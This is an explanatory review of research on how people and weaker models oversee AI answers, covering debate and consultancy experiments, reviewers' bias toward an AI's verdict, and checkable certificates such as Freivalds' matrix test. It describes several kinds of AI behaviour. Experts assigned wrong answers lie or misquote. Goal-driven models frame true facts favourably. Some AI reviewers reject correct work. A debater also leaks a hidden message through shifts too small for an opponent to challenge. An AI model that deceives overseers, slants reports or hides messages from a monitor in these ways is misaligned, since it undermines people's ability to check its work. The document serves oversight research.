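Khan and colleagues tested this with a model as the judge. When the experts could use only their own words, the judge's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because the experts defending wrong answers found it easier to lie. When the experts could use only quotes, the judge did much better than when they could use both quotes and their own words. On balance, then, the experts' explanations helped the wrong side. The researchers kept the explanations in their main experiment because they are easier for people to follow and closer to real use. Checking the quotes also didn't fully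 protect the model judges, which sometimes accepted quotes that the software had failed to match, even though their instructions said not to.

In the fraud file, this kind of software would catch the misquoted invoice, but not the missing bank account or a misleading interpretation of a genuine quote.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how models present true facts when they have a reason to favour one side. It uses 160 scenarios in which someone has to make a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each comes with three facts in favour and three against. A model summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once in a role with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. Neither set of instructions told it to mislead the reader.

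The 12 model set-ups rarely dropped the unfavourable facts, so a reader checking for the six facts would usually find them all. But when the models had a goal, they moved favourable facts forward and softened the unfavourable ones. The share of possible pairs in which a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by about 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The wording also became more favourable in every set-up. For instance, a model might describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

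Omission was easy to avoid in this test, because six short facts fit in a summary. An agent reporting on 400 pages has to leave out nearly everything, so it could favour one side through its choice of facts, without softening any of them. Giannouris and colleagues also measured only the summaries, so we don't know how many readers would have made a worse decision.

Language models can be misled by true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 14 models they tested accepted unsupported claims that a collection of true statements suggested, often even after another model had reviewed the same evidence.

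An opponent helps with framing only if the framing affects the question under debate. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says it is unsafe is right, but she chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge gives the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about who was to blame, which nobody had argued for or against.

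Their mathematical model shows why this can be hard to stop. In each round, the debater states a probability and shifts it slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden message. Her opponent can object only if a single number is too far off. The leaked information grows with the number of rounds times the square of the shift, so shifts too small to challenge individually can add up to a clear message. Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent also challenge the average error over many rounds. Random errors partly cancel in an average, but a steady bias doesn't, so averaging over 100 rounds can expose a bias about a tenth the size of one detectable in a single round. The judge has to do the extra checking. The work is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiment with real judges.

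### When the judge can see everything but lacks the skill

Hiding a story from the judge keeps an experiment simple, but a person often has trouble checking an AI's work because the work is difficult, even when she has all the evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions that covered reading comprehension, maths, logic, science and images, among other subjects. All the judges were language models, mostly weaker than the debaters.

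When the judges couldn't see the article, the results resembled those of Khan and colleagues. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and all but the weakest did better with debate than with no help. But every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the article itself instead of relying on a debate between two strong models.

On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, such as maths and logic, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. One of the two mid-strength judges improved slightly with debate, and the other showed no clear change. The weakest and strongest judges both did worse with a debate than without one. The strongest was the same model as the debaters, so it had no expert to learn from. More persuasive debaters also made less difference than they had with the stories.

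One explanation is that a judge can learn facts from a debate about a hidden story but may not be able to follow the arguments in a debate about a maths problem. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that judging a debate is unfamiliar work for models because developers train them mainly to answer questions. If so, training models to judge debates might help.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a more precise account of when an opponent is useful. They tested five pairs of models on hard programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote a solution and argued for it, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. In debate, another copy of the stronger model also examined the solution as a critic. The critic was free to agree, so neither copy had to argue against its own assessment.

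In three of the five pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many of the right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairs differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. If the critic claimed that an input would break the program, for example, the judge worked out what the program would do with it.

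The unsuccessful judges checked less when they had a critic. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the sampled correct verdicts when it heard only from the author, but in 16% to 31% when there was also a critic. It treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise, much as some second readers of mammograms seem to treat a colleague's recall. The critics in these two pairs were also no better than the judges at spotting errors. Because there were only five pairs, and both problems occurred in the same two, it is impossible to say which mattered more.

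In the successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements, including the critic's one objection, gave the same verdict as judges who also read the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. An auditor who gets one critical reading of an agent's report would probably lose little by skipping the argument that follows.

### Claims that people already have opinions about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could tell true claims about Covid-19 from false ones. People are more likely to have a prior opinion about Covid-19 than about why a fictional engineer smashed a radio. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the experts and could cite scientific sources. Each judge gave an answer before and after three rounds of discussion, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

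Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views and rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups.

The consultancy results depend a great deal on whether the consultant was right.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
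|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

About half the judges who were right changed their minds when a wrong consultant contradicted them. Overall, the judges caught 37% of the wrong verdicts and overruled 16% of the right ones.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on claims about ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They knew more than most of the judges but had no text that was hidden from them. The study included 507 people, and about half started with a false general belief about the technology in question.

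People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, but it ended only a little better than a coin toss. Combining the votes of small groups after a debate, giving more weight to confident members, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting group members discuss the question did not raise accuracy further.

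The model judges needed less help. When their instructions contained no planted false belief, the five commercial models got 85% to 93% of the claims right before reading any arguments. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

People with little knowledge gained from these debates, while most models gained little or nothing. Even after a debate, though, people were far less accurate than the commercial models. Like Khan and colleagues, Carro and colleagues found that confident people were more often right. Among those who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% had the correct answer, compared with 61% of people overall.

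### From the experiments to a real assistant

Researchers made the consultant wrong half the time to represent an AI that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. But most people would use a much better adviser than that, so the choice makes consultancy look bad and debate look good by comparison.

The Covid figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts and 100 are wrong. If people respond to it as they did to the consultants, they will approve 63 of the wrong verdicts and overrule 145 of the right ones. If they hear a debate instead and reach the right answer in 70.1% of cases, they will approve 30 wrong verdicts and overrule 269 right ones. They would make fewer mistakes overall with the single adviser, and fewest if they accepted every verdict. On these assumptions, debate gives more correct answers overall only if the adviser is right less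 than about 70% of the time.

People who knew that their adviser was usually right would presumably trust it more, so the real numbers would differ. Still, the nine-task experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports the same conclusion. One part examined cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions about hidden articles, the consultant was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with the consultant alone than with a debate. But judges usually believed the consultant when it was wrong, and they caught far more of its errors when an opponent argued back.

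Debate therefore makes most sense where approving a wrong verdict is much worse than overruling a right one, or where there is reason to suspect the AI is misleading people. It makes less sense as a routine check on an adviser with a good record. With a critic who is free to agree, judges may overrule fewer right verdicts, since the successful pairs in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues caught more errors without rejecting more good solutions.

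Most of these judges also knew that exactly one of two possible answers was right, so if one expert's argument failed, they could choose the other answer without understanding it. An auditor reading "no sign of fraud" doesn't know whether the alternative is a shared bank account, a forged delivery note or something nobody has thought of, and disproving one of these would not establish that the company was honest.

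Someone also has to prepare the opposing case. In the story experiments, the judge could skip reading the whole text only because both debaters had read it. In the fraud file, a second agent would have to read all 400 pages, so a machine would redo the investigation and a person would then review it. This may be worthwhile when an agent costs little to run. If debates revealed 3.5% of the file, as they did of the stories, the auditor would see about 14 pages. But the judges in these experiments ruled on disputes about far less material, so the proportion may not hold for a file this long.

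Two copies of the same model might also overlook the same page. In most of the experiments with AI debaters, both sides were copies of one model, which made them evenly matched but gave them similar blind spots. Assigning one copy the wrong answer partly made up for this, because that copy had to look for evidence against the other regardless of what it would have concluded itself. The auditor loses that guarantee if the critic is allowed to agree. If the critic reads the file and raises no objection, she has a second report of "no sign of fraud" but still can't tell from it whether either agent noticed pages 90 and 310.

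## Does access to the evidence help a reviewer who already knows the AI's answer?

When the AI is wrong, a reviewer who can look things up herself sometimes does better than a judge who hears only the debaters' arguments and the evidence they choose to quote. But knowing the AI's answer affects how she reads the evidence. In one experiment, people saw the AI's answer to each question and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Afterward they were right about as often as the AI, and more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer can help a reviewer who knows enough for that opinion to be useful.

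### Questioning a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on checks by reviewers who already know the AI's answer. The title refers to the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The AI in these experiments gave its own answer, unlike a consultant who has to defend an answer picked at random. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

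In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People first guessed without help, and 55% of their guesses were right. They then spent about seven minutes per question questioning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023. They could ask it anything but couldn't consult any other source. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand and chosen the questions so that it was right on three of each person's four.

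After the interrogation, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. They corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers (37.5%). To end up at 71%, they must also have gone wrong on about 103 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly (18%), so they lost more right answers than they gained.

Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one beforehand. Another 12 were slips, lucky guesses or cases where the person used outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the wrong answers, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from what it told them. That method depends on the model being inconsistent, so, as Recchia and colleagues point out, it would not work on a model that was consistently wrong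 or skilled at deception.

Before they started asking questions, half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They finished at 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned statistical test showed no clear benefit. In an exploratory analysis, they did better than the others when the model was wrong and not noticeably worse when it was right. This result needs repeating, but it is the most promising in the paper.

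An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a language model did better than the model alone or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations. On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

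Long interrogations may not have caused the mistakes, since people naturally ask more about hard questions. But the pattern suggests that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. A person and a model can beat either one alone in this way without the person ever catching an error by questioning. The advantage will shrink as models come to know nearly everything their reviewers know. (The reanalysis found no such pattern for questions about a written passage, so it doesn't explain why people did well on those.)

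### Twenty minutes of research per question

The second experiment gave reviewers access to much more evidence. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks, again on law, medicine and Lojban. The AI was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which answered 36 of the questions correctly. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read the AI's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using any AI, and gave a final estimate.

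Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by the same AI, that they might research to check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. Someone who accepted all 48 answers without reading them would have scored 75%, so the average participant did no better after about 16 hours of research. The lists may have failed because many of the questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a beginner somewhere useful.

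Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. It asked which of two sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences were identical except that one used the word *klaku* and the other *krixa*, so only the meanings of those two words could settle the question. The AI translated the whole sentence. A participant who looked up the word for "funeral" would find that the AI had translated it correctly and might trust its conclusion more, although both sentences contained that word. An auditor can make the same mistake by trusting an agent's conclusion more after confirming that the ten invoices it cites are genuine.

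The instructions for the first 67 participants may have encouraged this by telling anyone who finished early to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer. The instructions for the other 39 dropped that advice and offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

People could earn three-quarters of the bonus by copying the AI, so the bonus gave them little reason to doubt it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of people's over-reliance on AI to the usual ways of rewarding them. It tested a payment scheme designed to counter this, which significantly reduced over-reliance among 180 participants.

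It isn't certain that confirmation bias explains the result. A question that misled GPT-4 might also mislead someone searching the web, even if she had never seen the AI's answer. Ruling this out would require a large group who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers recruited only ten people to work without AI help, and didn't assign them at random. These ten averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%.

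The scores of the 106 clustered much more tightly around 75%, as they would if people usually ended up agreeing with the AI. Seeing its answer may have helped the weak researchers and held back the strong ones, though ten people are too few to be sure.

A reviewer and an independent researcher with similar average accuracy can also differ in how many of the AI's errors they expose. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, an independent researcher is right 73% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions, the researcher will disagree with the AI on 18 of the 25 it got wrong and on 20 of the 75 it got right. An arbiter then has 38 disputes to settle, which include most of the AI's errors. A reviewer who scores 74% by agreeing with the AI produces few disputes, so most of the AI's errors go unnoticed. In practice, people and AI tend to find the same questions hard, so an independent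 researcher would catch fewer than 18.

### Explanations and sources

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, separated the effect of seeing the evidence from that of seeing the AI's answer. They split 80 people into five groups, showed each group something different, and asked them to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to try to fool a fact-checker. The AI, ChatGPT running a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5, was correct on 78% of the claims.

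| What people saw with the claim | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| The passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

On average, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, and the explanation took them one minute per claim rather than two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than those who had no help. Those who spotted a wrong explanation had often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that a judge had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

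People who read the passages without knowing ChatGPT's answer were right on 54% of the claims it got wrong, compared with 43% for people who also read its explanation. The second group took slightly longer over each claim, so they weren't skipping the passages. With 16 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if knowing the answer biases how people read the evidence.

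Knowing the answer also led people to overrule fewer correct verdicts. At these rates, if ChatGPT gave 1,000 verdicts, people with only the passages would approve 101 wrong ones and overrule 164 right ones. People with both the passages and the explanation would approve 125 wrong ones and overrule 101 right ones. Hiding the answer would therefore help people catch 24 more errors, but they would also overrule 63 more correct verdicts. That is better for a reviewer who is looking for fraud, but worse if both mistakes do equal harm.

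Arguments for both sides protected people from ChatGPT's errors about as well as the passages did, but people who read them lost much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss, possibly because their participants could then ask the model which answer it preferred, whereas participants in this study had to choose between two arguments, either of which might contain invented facts.

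An AI can also give a reviewer evidence without giving its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with help from an AI that searched the web, selected quotations and reached a verdict. On the 280 sentences where this AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of people working without it.

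When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on the others. The researchers then let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the rest to people who saw only this evidence. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same arrangement with unaided people.

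As people became more practised, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and help that revealed more of the AI's opinion began to do harm. With this method, the AI also chooses what people read, so an auditor could still miss the shared bank account.

A reviewer with access to the evidence may not look at it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of the AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 people evaluated an AI's fact-checks with two source documents one click away on the same screen. People consistently said the documents were the most useful thing they had, but used them less when the AI also gave an explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. Reviewers who are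 less inclined to suspect an error may therefore also be less likely to check the evidence.

### When the correct answer is easy to work out

Many of the people in these experiments lacked the knowledge to judge the evidence. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) largely avoided that problem. In the study, each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with five answers already labelled correct or incorrect, along with a grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers then had to enter the grade they thought the student deserved.

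For some teachers, four of the answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested grade of 5 was too harsh. For others, only one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that the suggested grade came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. Adjusting for differences between the teachers put the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no clear difference.

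The label mattered less than the suggested grade. If every teacher had left the harsh grade at 5, the average error would have been 3 points. Teachers corrected only about half of that error, even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake and finding the correct total required only counting to four. Some may have departed from the official total for reasons such as giving partial credit, but the main result held when the researchers allowed a point either way. The teachers also had little at stake, since each graded a single imaginary student in return for a €0.50 donation to charity.

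It is unclear why an AI's harshness would be more persuasive than a colleague's. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The paper's statistical analysis supports this explanation, but the teachers rated the grader only after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the AI as less capable than the colleague on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its competence. The effect seemed larger among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

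Doctors can also overlook evidence that an AI is wrong. The trade publication DHInsights describes an experiment by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one version, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it. The doctors could see these results but did not notice that the treatment was useless.

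### When a longer account makes reviewers reject good work

AI agents often describe step by step how they reached a conclusion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a thorough account made reviewers more alert when the reviewers were AI models. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against extracts from customer reviews. In one case, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville that was cheap and had good food and service. The recommended restaurant either met all three requirements or failed exactly one. If it failed one, the extracts always included the one that showed the failure.

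The researchers kept the recommendation and the extracts the same but varied the account that came with them. The versions ranged from no account to a walkthrough of each requirement with a claim that the evidence had been double-checked. The researchers wrote these accounts from a template, not from a record of what any AI had done.

The AI reviewers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations however long the account was. But in the main version of the test, they rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one. If 100 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers given the detailed account would catch about one more wrong recommendation and reject 189 more correct ones.

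The problem arose partly because the extracts didn't name the restaurants they described. A reviewer who can't tell which restaurant had the "substandard meal" has a good reason not to approve. The models could report low confidence, but they still had to accept or reject. When the researchers labelled each extract with its restaurant, false overrules fell sharply, but for three of the five models they still rose as the account grew longer. These models seem to have treated every step in the account as something they had to confirm, and rejected the recommendation when they couldn't. The worst affected, Qwen3-Next-80B, was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one.

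The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less, so this doesn't hold for AI reviewers in general. It may not hold for people either, since none took part. The test used only 19 tasks, and the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always in view, so a detailed account might still hide an error that takes work to find.

People can also trust an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions less weight than they deserved, whereas the radiologists shown deliberately wrong ratings had followed them too readily. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore reduce over-reliance on the AI but probably increase under-reliance.

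### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to her own answer has a reason to look more closely if the AI's answer differs. To test this, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and choose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested both the ingredient and the replacement, but in a quarter of the pictures it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

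Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. In the first, they had to decide before they saw the suggestion and could then change their minds. In the second, they had to click a button to see it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

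| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people without an AI. Their overall success rate hardly changed, at 57%, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a pause.

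The designs that made people think seemed more complex to them, and people tended to do worst on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system most. A company that chose software based on its employees' preferences could easily pick the version that let the most errors through. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy mental effort got the whole task right 11% of the time with these designs, up from 2%. The others improved from 3% to 6%, a difference that may be due to chance.

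What a reviewer does before committing to an answer also matters. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people recorded an estimate, then saw the AI's answer, and only then looked at the evidence. In a blinded reading, they would have looked at the evidence before recording an estimate or seeing the AI's answer.

An online shopping experiment suggests that reading the evidence before seeing the AI's answer is better. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summary first, and much less when they had already read the reviews. Negative summaries were especially influential. But the experiment measured influence, and being harder to influence is an advantage only when the summary is misleading.

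Reading the evidence first also gives up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. An auditor has to read the 400 pages in a company's file to form an opinion based on it. She could write down a hunch in ten seconds, but it would be of little use.

### When the reviewer lacks the skill

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people's initial guesses were right only 55% of the time. Someone who has guessed at the grammar of Lojban has no good reason to keep her guess when a model that is usually right disagrees, and recording the guess first doesn't add to what she knows about the grammar.

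Confidence can make people keep their own answers, even when that confidence is misplaced. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people answered a question, rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and then learned that an AI disagreed. After accounting for whether the person and the AI were right, each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. People therefore seem to have kept their answers partly because they felt sure, regardless of accuracy. Deciding first would help a confident expert resist a bad suggestion, but it would also make a confident beginner more likely to reject a good one.

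Breaking the work into steps has a similar weakness. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people worked through a problem's intermediate steps and compared them with the AI's. This could reduce their reliance on wrong advice, but those who got a step wrong were liable to reject correct advice. The nurses' trial of independent double checks found much the same limit among less experienced staff.

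## Which conclusions can be checked for less work than it took to reach them?

A reviewer can sometimes check a solution without the skill or time needed to solve the problem. If an AI system supplies the right material, she can confirm in seconds some conclusions that took it days to reach. This works best when the AI reports that something exists, such as a flaw, and can point to it. It usually fails when the AI reports that there is nothing to find. Mathematics has some exceptions, including two very long proofs that AI agents wrote in 2026 in a form a computer can check.

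### Certificates

Suppose an AI reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. A reviewer with only that verdict could divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on, but she wouldn't find a factor until she reached 83. If the AI adds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, she needs only one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, because they let her check the conclusion without repeating the search. For a number with hundreds of digits, the search might take a computer years, while the multiplication would take a tiny fraction of a second.

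An input that crashes a program is also a certificate. Anyone can run the program on that input and watch it crash, without reading the code or knowing how the AI found the problem. The AI code reviewers in the Django experiment backed most of their rejections with this kind of evidence.

Computer scientists judge a checking procedure by its soundness and completeness. It is sound if a wrong conclusion fails the check, whatever the AI supplies in support, and complete if a right conclusion passes, as long as the AI supplies what it should. A reviewer will approve wrong verdicts if the check isn't sound and overrule right ones if it isn't complete.

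Multiplying two factors is a perfect check in both respects, but a failed certificate doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. If the AI had offered 83 × 96, the product would not have been 8,051. The number would still not be prime, but the reviewer would not yet have a good reason to believe that.

### Checking a large calculation with random numbers

Many conclusions have no certificate as simple as a pair of factors, but a random test can sometimes work almost as well. The best-known example is Rusins Freivalds's 1977 method for checking the product of two matrices (rectangular grids of numbers).

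Multiplying two grids of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, because the answer has a million entries and each needs 1,000. Suppose an AI reports that the product of grids A and B is C. To test this, the reviewer picks a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies B by the list, then A by the result. Separately, she multiplies C by the original list. The two results always match if C is right, and differ at least half the time if it is wrong.

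A small example shows how the check can catch or miss an error. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI reports 51 instead of 50. There are four possible lists.

| Random list | A × (B × list) | Reported product × list | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
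| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The same reasoning works for grids of any size. Suppose C has a wrong entry, and the reviewer has chosen every number in her list except the one for that entry's column. Changing this last number from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that row by the size of the error. The mismatch can therefore be zero for at most one of the two choices, even if other errors in C partly cancel this one.

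If she repeats the test ten times with a new list each time, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance (just under 0.1%) of passing every round. Each round multiplies a grid by a list three times, which takes a million ordinary multiplications each time. Ten rounds take about 30 million, compared with a billion for redoing the calculation. The AI must submit its answer before it has access to the lists, since otherwise it could report a wrong product whose errors cancel out in the test.

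Checking random entries would be much less efficient. If one entry in a million is wrong, the reviewer would have to recompute about three million random entries for a 95% chance of finding it, three times the work of the original calculation. Freivalds' test takes less work because every random list mixes all million entries together, so a single error has at least an even chance of affecting the result.

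### When the person checking makes mistakes

Freivalds' test assumes that the reviewer's arithmetic is perfect, but Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol that allows for a person who sometimes makes mistakes and an AI that sometimes answers badly. The claim stays fixed throughout, and the reviewer decides in advance how many rounds she can manage. In each round, she picks a detail, asks the AI for the material she needs to check it, and does the check. She rejects the claim if any check fails or if she runs out of rounds before she has enough evidence.

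The protocol's guarantees depend on three numbers, which somebody has to justify for the task in question:

- the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the reviewer does it correctly (50% for Freivalds' test)
- the lowest chance that she does the check correctly
- the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an answer good enough to pass.

Suppose she does each Freivalds check correctly at least 99% of the time. The chance of catching a wrong product in one round is then at least 0.99 × 0.5, or 49.5%, so a wrong product passes at most 50.5% of the time. She starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by 0.505 after each pass, which roughly doubles it. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, she accepts only when the score reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, which takes five passes. The 5% limit holds however the AI adapts its answers to her questions.

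A right product also has to survive all five rounds, and it can fail if either the AI or the reviewer slips. In the paper's worked example, the reviewer wants to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. She has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the rounds. The paper's formulas give these limits:

| Rounds | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products accepted, at least |
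|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only five rounds meet both targets.

The reviewer could instead spend the same total effort multiplying the two grids herself once. Under the paper's assumptions, she would then accept up to 6.2% of wrong products and just miss the target. If the multiplication is only half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, the figure falls to 3.4% and she easily meets both targets. Nobody has measured these demands in human reviewers, so it isn't clear that five small checks are better than one large one.

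The protocol gives no credit for questions that only ask the AI for clarification. One of the paper's simulations suggests a reason for this rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed another model's answers and could challenge whatever looked weak, but had no prescribed checks to carry out. On a set of difficult science questions, it accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones without asking for a change. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. It may not have followed the harder arguments well enough to find their weak points.

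### One conflict among 100 requirements

Zhang and colleagues' example of a conference schedule shows where random checks stop being useful. The organiser has to check 100 requirements for ten sessions. The speakers and room must be available for each session, and no two sessions can need the same room or speaker at the same time.

Suppose the schedule breaks exactly one of the 100 requirements. If the organiser picks a requirement at random, she has a 1% chance of picking the broken one. If she puts each requirement back before drawing again, she needs 299 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it. Checking every requirement on the list would take 100 checks and would certainly find it, assuming she makes no mistakes.

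If she does each check correctly only 90% of the time, the number of passed checks she needs to accept the schedule with the same confidence rises to 332. If she also uses four out of five checks to follow up on things that look suspicious, and picks only one in five at random, it rises to 1,663. Her hunches may well find the conflict sooner, but nobody can give a guaranteed figure for how much they help. Over that many checks she would almost certainly make a mistake, and one mistake can be enough to make her reject a good schedule.

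The organiser could avoid repeats by setting aside each requirement after checking it, but she would still need 95 checks for a 95% chance of finding a single broken one. Random checks save work only when a wrong conclusion involves many errors. If the schedule broke ten of the 100 requirements, 29 random draws would be enough. Freivalds' test makes one error show up in many places, but the organiser has no way to combine her requirements to do the same.

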